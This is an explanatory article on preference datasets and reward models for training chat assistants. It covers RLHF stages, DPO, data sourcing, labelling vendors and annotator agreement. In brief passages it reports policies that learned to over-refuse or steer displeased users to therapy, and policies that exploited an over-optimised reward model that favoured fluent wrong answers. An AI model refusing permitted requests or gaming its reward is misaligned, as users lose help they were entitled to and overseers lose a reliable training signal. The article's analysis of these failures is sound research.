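# Preference datasets and multi-objective reward models for training chat assistants

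## What preference data and reward models do in training a chat assistant

A chat assistant is a language model trained to answer people's messages. Much of that training relies on judgements about which of two answers is better. Each judgement produces a *preference pair*, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers use many thousands of pairs to train a *reward model*, a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict the judges' preference. They then train the assistant to write answers that score well. When the judges are people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but increasingly the judges are language models.

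### The stages of training

Training a chat assistant starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model contains a lot of information, but it continues text where a user would want a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, federal funds for religious organisations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

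The first step in turning a pretrained language model into a chat assistant is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes several limits of imitation. Good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single answer is correct. Examples also don't show the model what to avoid, as rejected answers do.

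The next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model, sometimes alongside others, writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better of two. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chat models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because officeholders change. The user preferred the second answer. Judges can also rank more than two answers. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT ranked four to nine at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

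Developers then train the reward model. They usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer is preferred to the other. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions. The reward model does not have to be the same size as the assistant. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to train assistants with up to 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

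In the last stage, the assistant learns from the reward model's scores. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, an action is a whole answer. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts in this stage, and no person labelled any of the answers.

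Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and is reliable mainly on answers resembling them. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, usually the fine-tuned model. This charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward that the policy receives is

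score(x, y) − β · log [ probability of y under the policy ÷ probability of y under the starting model ]

An answer incurs no penalty if the policy is no more likely to write it than the starting model was. If training has made the answer a thousand times more likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1000), or about 0.7 points, and the reward model must score the answer that much higher to offset it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the penalty also keeps answers varied. Without it, the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

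It is less clear how heavy the penalty should be. Bai, Jones and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. The penalty typically came to less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that they could have done without it. OpenAI's researchers deliberately varied the coefficient in their work on summaries. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web article on that work, reports that past some point the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose, an effect known as over-optimisation.

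A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, so every reply requires generating N answers. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16. They called this method rejection sampling, but Lambert uses that term only when the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers.

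### Why people compare answers, and why a model takes over from them

Preference data and reward models are an indirect way to tell a program what is wanted. They are useful because, for most of what people ask of an assistant, nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer that training could optimise directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures the task, but training will often produce behaviour that scores well on the formula without doing what the designer wanted.

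Simple formulas can also score text. ROUGE, long a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. The conference version of OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that people judged summaries from a policy trained on a learned reward to be better than those from optimising ROUGE. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a similar weakness in BLEU, a related measure from machine translation, which it says misses the content that people care about and so gives a noisy reward for open-ended writing.

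People can often recognise a good answer that they could neither define nor write. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage on tasks that people can easily judge by intuition but would struggle to express as rules for a program. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning.

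A reward model takes the place of human judges during training because the process requires so many judgements. The summarisation policy wrote a summary and received a score a million times. At a minute each, a million judgements would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and a second training run would need another million. The researchers instead collected some 64,000 comparisons once and let the reward model extrapolate from them. The policy therefore learns from a prediction of the judges' opinion, and OpenAI called the reward model "only a proxy" for human preferences. Most of the ways this kind of training fails stem from using that prediction in place of human judgement.

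### Origins, 2017 to 2022

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against it. Most of the tasks needed only fifteen minutes to five hours of feedback, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons, even though it was unclear how to write a reward formula for one.

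Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to pretrained language models. In summarisation work from 2020, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to summarise Reddit posts outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only had supervised training. Some of the improvement came from length, since labellers liked longer summaries and the models wrote them. Labellers preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by the posts' own authors in 70% of comparisons, but this fell to 65% once the researchers controlled for length.

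InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a pretrained model more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The training took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

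Anthropic's paper followed in April 2022. The company gathered separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for some weeks it retrained the reward model and the policy on fresh comparisons roughly every week. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year and said in its announcement, which Lambert quotes, that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

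### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same pairs can train the policy without a separate reward model. Their argument starts from the penalised reward above. For any given scoring function, the policy that does best under the penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Read backwards, this means that every policy implies a scoring function, namely

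β · log [ probability of y under the policy ÷ probability of y under the starting model ]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one is compared with the other. A developer can therefore put this implied score where the reward model's score would have gone and train the policy on the pairs directly. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less so, with most force on pairs that the implied score still gets wrong.

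Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and short dialogue. Open developers adopted it widely from late 2023, after some of them found that it needed a lower learning rate. Lambert judges that methods based on reinforcement learning have nevertheless continued to prevail, though they require much more infrastructure. In its basic form, DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset, while a reward model can also score new answers from the model being trained.

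### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need preference data because a program can check the result. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and give a reward only if the result is right. The 2024 Tülu 3 paper, which Lambert co-wrote, named this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to training its reasoning model R1. The method has largely replaced learned rewards for such tasks, but R1's training still ended with a stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

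Chat responses have no correct answer to check against, and what a model learns from solving checkable problems does not seem to make up for this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) held the training recipe fixed and varied the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. Quality in open-ended conversation stayed low with a verifier, whatever the prompts, and improved only with a reward model. Surprisingly, training on chat prompts scored by a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as training on verifiable maths problems. Mixing chat and maths prompts under one reward model kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains in conversation.

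### When one answer is better in one way and worse in another

Which reply is "better" can depend on the quality a judge values most. Suppose a user writes, "I took two paracetamol an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I have ibuprofen as well?" The assistant could reply that most adults can safely take both, give the usual dose, and list people who should not, such as those with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease. Or it could reply that an AI system cannot give medical advice and that the user should ask a pharmacist. A judge who prioritizes helpfulness will choose the first reply, while one who prioritizes avoiding harm may well choose the second because it cannot lead anyone to a wrong dose. If the instructions only ask for the better answer, each judge decides which quality matters more, and the label does not record how they decided.

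Bai and colleagues measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Reward models that they trained mainly for one did much worse than chance at predicting judgements about the other. Larger models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data did far better on both, but a policy trained with a balanced reward model could still be unbalanced. At one stage, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to flat refusals already scoring very well on harmful requests, and to refusing being easier to learn than helping. They partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for help.

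Reward models can also prefer a fluent but wrong answer to an honest one. In one test, a user asks how a US presidential election works. One answer apologizes for not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation that gives the total number of electors as 270, which is actually the number a candidate needs to win. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the explanation, even though the apology was the better answer. A developer could not tell from the score alone that the models had favored polish over accuracy. A *multi-objective* reward model addresses this by scoring each *criterion*, such as correctness or safety, separately, and the developer decides how much each should count.

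## Choosing the prompts, the answers and the kind of judgement to ask for

A reward model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or safe answers from unsafe ones, only if the answers in its training pairs differ in correctness or safety. Before labelling starts, the developer chooses which prompts to use, which models answer them, and what to ask the judge, and these choices largely determine whether the pairs differ in those ways.

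### Prompts

The most realistic prompts come from logs of real use. WildChat contains conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share with researchers, and ShareGPT gathered conversations that users chose to post online. Raw logs need sorting before use. For the reward model benchmark *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to rate the quality of prompts and another to sort them by topic, then inspected the results by hand. They cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865, about 70% of which came from real conversations.

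Paying people to write prompts gives more control over the topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each of 1,500 participants for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. When free to choose, participants tended to ask about recipes, travel and popular culture. Asking for controversial topics added conversations about abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

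Difficulty matters too, since a judge has no basis for preferring one answer when every model answers a prompt equally well. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept only prompts that had a clear intent, were not too simple and allowed an objectively better answer. They dropped creative writing because a request for a bedtime story has many good answers. These rules produce cleaner labels, but users do ask chat assistants for bedtime stories, and the reward model must then score them without having trained on any.

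The prompts should also resemble those used to train the policy in reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained a policy on prompts from one collection with a reward model trained only on prompts from another, the policy performed significantly worse. Of two public collections in their benchmark tests, Skywork's was better for safety and staying on topic, Tülu 3's was better for factual accuracy, and reward models trained on both had the best average scores.

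### Answers from many models or from the model in training

A developer can collect answers from a pool of many models or use *on-policy data*, which comes from the model being trained. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, that practitioners use the term loosely to include answers from closely related models. The case for on-policy data is that it trains the reward model on the kind of answers it will score during reinforcement learning.

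A reward model trained on pooled answers can also learn to score them by which model's style they resemble, rather than by their quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models. The strongest predictor they found of whether a reward model ranked a pair correctly was which models had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of well-liked models, and did much worse on unseen pairs in which a less popular model had won. Learning this preference is of little use in reinforcement learning, where one policy writes every answer.

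Zhang and colleagues tested this choice on medical questions. They trained one reward model on pairs from the policy's own starting model and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for both. The policy trained with the first reward model beat a fixed opponent in 26.8% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the second did so in 22.4%. Combining the two sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, which checks answers against criteria written by experts, did not change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's answers led the reward model to learn surface features that the judge favoured.

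The advantage of on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained, depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to compare on-policy answers with those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models. Llama 3 8B's win rate on a chat benchmark rose by 9.5 points with its own answers and by 3.1 with UltraFeedback. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points with its own answers and 12.7 with UltraFeedback. But once Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, a second round with its own answers added 12.5 points, while more UltraFeedback answers added only 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers early in this training and high-quality ones later. A developer with a weak starting model might therefore do best to begin with answers from many models and then switch to the model's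 own.

Malik and colleagues found that it also matters how close the reward model's starting point is to the policy. They trained one policy against 17 reward models, and those built on a different branch of the same model family often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored highly on the benchmark. The experiment did not vary where the answers came from, so it supports using on-policy data only indirectly.

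Answers from one model can be too alike to show what people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, their choices can't show which they prefer. Across 21 models, four ordinary samples included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values in one go, the figure rose to 60%. Pairs made this way taught models to express a chosen set of values, while ordinary samples barely did, even when they came from 21 different models.

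### Binary choices, grades and ties

The simplest approach is to ask a judge which of two answers is better. Many developers also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most developers then reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" labels before training.

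Suppose a judge rates two answers to one prompt 5 and 1, and two answers to another prompt 3 and 2. After the reduction, the pairs look identical. The usual training loss for a pair is

−log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability. If the reward model currently puts a gap of 1 point between the answers in each pair, both losses are 0.31, and training pushes equally hard on both. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap before applying σ. If the margin is the difference in ratings, 4 for the first pair and 1 for the second, the losses become 3.05 and 0.69, and training works harder to separate the answers that the judge found far apart.

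A margin still does not record how good the answers were. Ratings of 5 and 4 give the same margin as ratings of 2 and 1, so a "chosen" answer can be poor and just be better than the alternative.

In principle, binary labels can show how strong a preference is if enough people judge the same pair, since a nine-to-one split implies a larger gap than a six-to-four split. But Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so a reward model trained on either has to infer strength from patterns across different prompts.

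The gains from keeping the grades have been modest so far. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *ResponseRank* (2025) used annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear, but its gain of 0.6 points on a standard benchmark was not statistically significant. Self-reported strength is noisy, and annotators' response times were no better as a signal. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the method, because margins come with no account of how judges arrive at their grades. They instead treat the task as ordinal regression, in which a model predicts which of several ordered grades a judge will give.

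Strong preferences may pose a further problem. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models memorised the already easy pairs, where the gap between the users' ratings was large, but a large gap barely helped on unseen pairs. They would rather a reward model used its capacity on pairs with similar ratings.

Sometimes two answers are equally good, and a scale without a midpoint forces the judge to invent a preference. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", making the judge choose between "red" and "green" teaches the reward model a difference in quality that doesn't exist. Arena, a public site where users compare chat models, lets them declare a tie.

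### Ratings in PRISM, best of four in Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues at Meta built with their more varied answers, ask for very different judgements.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries |
| Language | almost entirely English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
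| Opening prompt | written by the participant | preset or written by the annotator |
| Answers at first | up to four, from different models | four, three of them written to differ in values |
| Judgement | a rating from 1 to 100 for each answer | the best of the four |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |

PRISM's participants rated answers by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the number, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because a developer can turn ratings into rankings but cannot turn rankings into ratings. Four different ratings give six ordered pairs, along with the size of the gap in each pair. But ratings take more mental effort than rankings, which adds noise, and one person's 70 may be another's 50.

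Picking the best of four answers is easier than ranking them all, but it gives only three pairs, the winner against each of the others, and leaves those three unordered. Community Alignment makes up for some of this by having at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

### What best-of-N labels can recover

Choosing the best of several answers is a common way to make preference pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from it. They assume that each answer has a true quality and that the judge always finds the best of N. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same model. With unlimited data, the learned score of an answer y is then

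log [ probability that y is the best-of-N choice ÷ probability of y in a single draw ]

plus a constant for the prompt. These scores put the answers in their true order. When no single answer is very likely, the formula implies that the gap between answers y and y′ is about

(N − 1) · log [ F(y) ÷ F(y′) ]

where F(y) is the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. With N = 4, an answer better than 80% of the others scores about 2.1 points above one better than 40%, whether the real difference in quality is slight or enormous. The labels therefore recover the order of the answers but not how much better one is than another.

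Developers usually take the rejected answer from the same N candidates, picking either a random one or the worst. A perfect judge then always prefers the better answer in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model can match a probability of 100% only with an infinite gap between their scores, so the result depends partly on the limits built into the reward model. The difference from the simple case shrinks as N grows. The analysis leaves out the mistakes human judges make.

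A larger N widens the gaps between scores, which makes the order easier to learn from few labels. But nearly every comparison then involves a top answer, so the reward model gets little training in ranking middling ones. In a test with an existing reward model as judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the second set needed half as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap.

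For safety data, adding more low-scoring candidate answers improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. This is because flawed but harmless answers rank between harmful and acceptable ones, which widens the gap that is most important for the reward model to learn.

### Conversations with several turns

When a judge compares answers partway through a conversation, everything before those answers becomes the prompt. The conversation usually continues from the chosen answer, so a four-turn conversation can yield four training examples.

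After the first turn in PRISM, only the highest-rated model continues, and it writes two answers each turn. These answers are more alike than answers from different models, and their ratings are closer together. They are harder to compare, but the reward model cannot distinguish them by which model wrote them. In Community Alignment, people choose among four answers at every turn.

Lambert asks whether the person who writes the prompts should also judge the answers, since people may favour replies that agree with them. Separating the roles is awkward in a live conversation, because the next message depends on which answer the judge chose.

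### Pairs and signals that need no hired judge

Developers can label some pairs without anyone comparing the answers. In maths, a correct solution can be the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Developers can also build pairs around a constraint. In Lambert's example, the prompt is for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The model writes one poem with that instruction and one without it, and both are stored under the full prompt, with the first as the chosen answer. However, the poems may differ in other ways. Lambert's unconstrained poem was also worse in other ways, so a reward model could learn to prefer the chosen poem without learning anything about constraints. When Malik and colleagues built similar examples for their benchmark, they used code to check the constraint and then checked by hand that following it had not spoiled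 the answer.

Ordinary use of an assistant also produces feedback. A thumbs up or down applies to a single answer, so developers need a training method that accepts unpaired labels. Users may also give flattering answers a thumbs up.

A user's next message can give more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as "revise it". About 13% of the conversations contained such signs. An answer that drew a complaint became the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit, which became the chosen one. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both answers but was given the summary only for the chosen one. The final dataset has 20,281 examples.

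The user therefore never saw the chosen answer, and the label depends on how GPT-4 interpreted the complaint. GPT-4 agreed moderately with human experts on dissatisfaction, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on UltraFeedback's prompts in five of six matched comparisons on a standard chat benchmark, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

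Some users ask for harmful things, such as unfiltered answers, so Shi and colleagues told the models to keep the chosen answers safe and filtered out some conversations. They warn that these measures are not foolproof. The data also over-represents unhappy users, who were about twice as likely as satisfied ones to comment on an answer.

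## Collecting judgements from people

Most developers who want human preference labels buy them from a company that recruits and manages annotators. Preparing the purchase takes months, and careless work at any stage can ruin the labels. The process can vary widely. Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) relied on a few dozen regular crowdworkers and hardly checked their labels, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) used thousands of annotators and applied rules to filter their labels.

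### Vendors, contracts and six weeks of deliveries

Labelling companies such as Scale AI have more customers than they can serve. Lambert reports that they favour customers with large budgets and well-known names, so a new team may struggle to get data quickly. They often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. Some have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Their default contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, which may be one reason so little of it is public.

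The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, usually a long document covering priorities and difficult cases. Specialists in maths and coding are in such demand that the buyer must book them weeks ahead. If the buyer's model is late, the buyer cannot easily postpone the work because the vendor has already assigned people to it.

In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the early batches to find misunderstandings and correct the instructions, and expects to throw away more of this data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

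This schedule only works if the buyer can train on each batch as it arrives. Otherwise the vendor learns too late what to change, and the buyer may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used to train a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the work.

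### HH-RLHF: crowdworkers in conversation with the model

Anthropic hired people directly through the online marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues limited Mechanical Turk to US workers with the site's "master" qualification, because spot-checks suggested that a wider pool produced worse data. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge answers well. They kept the best and later had a regular group of about 30, half of them from Upwork.

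The workers contributed to two separate collections. For helpfulness, a worker asked the model for any kind of help with text, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and continued the conversation from that answer. For harmlessness, a worker tried to provoke bad behaviour (*red-teaming*), for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The published data contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

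Anthropic mostly left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it warned them about invented facts. In one example from the instructions, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply of $317 is "a terrible response" because the model could not look up fares. A good reply explains this and gives a rough estimate. The warning had limited effect, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

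Red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful answer, so they tended to get worse turn by turn. This suited the study of bad behaviour, but Bai and colleagues believe this method made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to have workers choose the better answer even when the request is harmful.

Researchers usually check labellers by labelling a small set of "golden" examples themselves, mixing these into everyone's work and seeing whose labels match. That is difficult when every worker is having a different conversation. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's choices instead, but workers who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because the better answer to a hard question is less obvious. Selecting workers by agreement would therefore have favoured easy conversations. In a later check on about 320 comparisons,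 Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, although they suspected the sample was unusually hard.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: several specialists for each pair

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rate HH-RLHF's quality as poor, citing its limited controls and the weak models that wrote its answers. Their own dataset has 40,476 comparisons covering general requests, science, coding and 13 languages other than English. Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for coding questions, and fluency in the language for multilingual questions.

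Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could instead mark both answers as invalid. They had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but not use a language model.

The guidelines are much more detailed than Anthropic's. They rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and allow length or complexity to decide only when all else is equal. Annotators must also weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the men's European football championship in 2024. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets both right but names England, because the user asked about the winner.

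Annotators had to skip unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. They would have skipped a question about taking ibuprofen on top of paracetamol, for example, so a reward model trained only on this data has few examples to learn from where helpfulness and safety conflict.

Wang and colleagues then combine the labels for each pair as follows:

1. Drop the pair if anyone marked both answers as invalid.
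2. Keep the three labels that are closest to each other.
3. Drop the pair if those three labels span more than 2 points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The closest three, −2, −2 and −1, span 1 point and average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the dataset records that the first answer is better. Two of the five people preferred the second answer, one of them strongly, but the final label does not reflect this. The average of all five labels is −0.2, which would round to 0, a tie, and Wang and colleagues leave ties out of reward model training. The filter here turns a pair with no clear winner into a training example with a fairly strong preference.

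### What an agreement of 0.89 measures

Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.890 on a statistic called *weighted Cohen's kappa*, and take values above 0.8 as strong. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would if their labels were shuffled at random. The weighted version counts larger disagreements more heavily. With the quadratic weights used here, a disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two labels, so −2 against −1 counts as 1, −1 against +1 as 4, and −3 against +3 as 36.

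The filter raises this figure by design, because it removes the labels that disagree most. In an extreme case, where three annotators ignore the answers and each choose one of the six labels by rolling a die, kappa is 0 before filtering. The 2-point limit then removes about 72% of the pairs, and kappa among the rest is about 0.8. With five such annotators, the limit removes nothing, because at least three of the five labels must fall on the same side of zero, and labels on the same side are never more than 2 points apart.

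Reward models trained on this data did well on benchmarks, which they could not have done if annotators had labelled at random. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa partly to filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The kappa of 0.89 measures consistency only among the labels kept after filtering, so it doesn't show how often two annotators would agree on a new pair. Estimating that would require the kappa of all the labels before filtering.

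Kappa also depends on how much of the scale people use. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave labels around −2 and +2, while Translated's multilingual annotators stayed closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and 0.896 for the general ones. A rough calculation from the published spread of labels gives a typical gap of about one point between two annotators in both groups, so the multilingual kappa is lower mainly because milder labels leave less room for disagreement by chance.

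InstructGPT's figures look worse but measure something simpler, namely how often two people made the same choice.

| Collection | Whose labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | screened labellers, with each other | same choice | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | unscreened labellers, with each other | same choice | 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF | researchers with crowdworkers | same choice | about 63% |
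| HelpSteer3-Preference | the labels that survived filtering | weighted kappa | 0.890 |

With two options and no ties, people who choose at random agree half the time, so 72.6% corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.45. This kappa is still not comparable with 0.89, because it gives no credit for near misses and includes the dissenters. OpenAI had screened its labellers partly on whether they ranked answers as its researchers did, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Yet the unscreened group that Ouyang and colleagues hired from the same vendors agreed with each other slightly more than the screened labellers did.

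### Disagreement as noise, or as a difference between people

One view is that each pair has a better answer and that disagreement comes from mistakes. Suppose all labellers are equally likely to pick the better answer and make mistakes independently. Agreement of 72.6% then means that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, and that a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time. On this view, it makes sense to pay several people to judge each pair and discard the outliers. Wang and colleagues follow this logic in HelpSteer3-Preference, dropping pairs with large disagreements as either too subjective or a sign that annotators missed something important.

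The other view is that people disagree because they want different things. If 84% of people really prefer one answer and 16% the other, two people chosen at random will also agree about 73% of the time. A majority vote then discards real preferences, such as a grieving user's preference for a religious reply, rather than correcting mistakes. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on such subjective matters without bias.

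Labellers can disagree because they make careless errors or because their preferences differ, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. Asking the same people again later would help, because careless errors should change and settled preferences should not. Ouyang and colleagues instead split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the labellers left out and 72.4% accurate on the labellers they were trained on. The drop is small, so these labellers' preferences had much in common. But the labellers had all come through the same vendors and screening, so the result may not extend to the public.

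Differing instructions also produce disagreement. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller who carefully followed both instructions could give the same pair of responses opposite labels.

If preferences differ, it matters whose labels a developer collects. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. None was 65 or older. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. Among the workers who answered Anthropic's survey, 82% of the general pool and 68% of the selected group were white, and nobody in the selected group was over 54. HelpSteer3-Preference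 drew on annotators in 77 countries, but 85% of those who handled general requests were in the United States, Britain and Canada. For coding, the largest shares came from the United States, India and Egypt.

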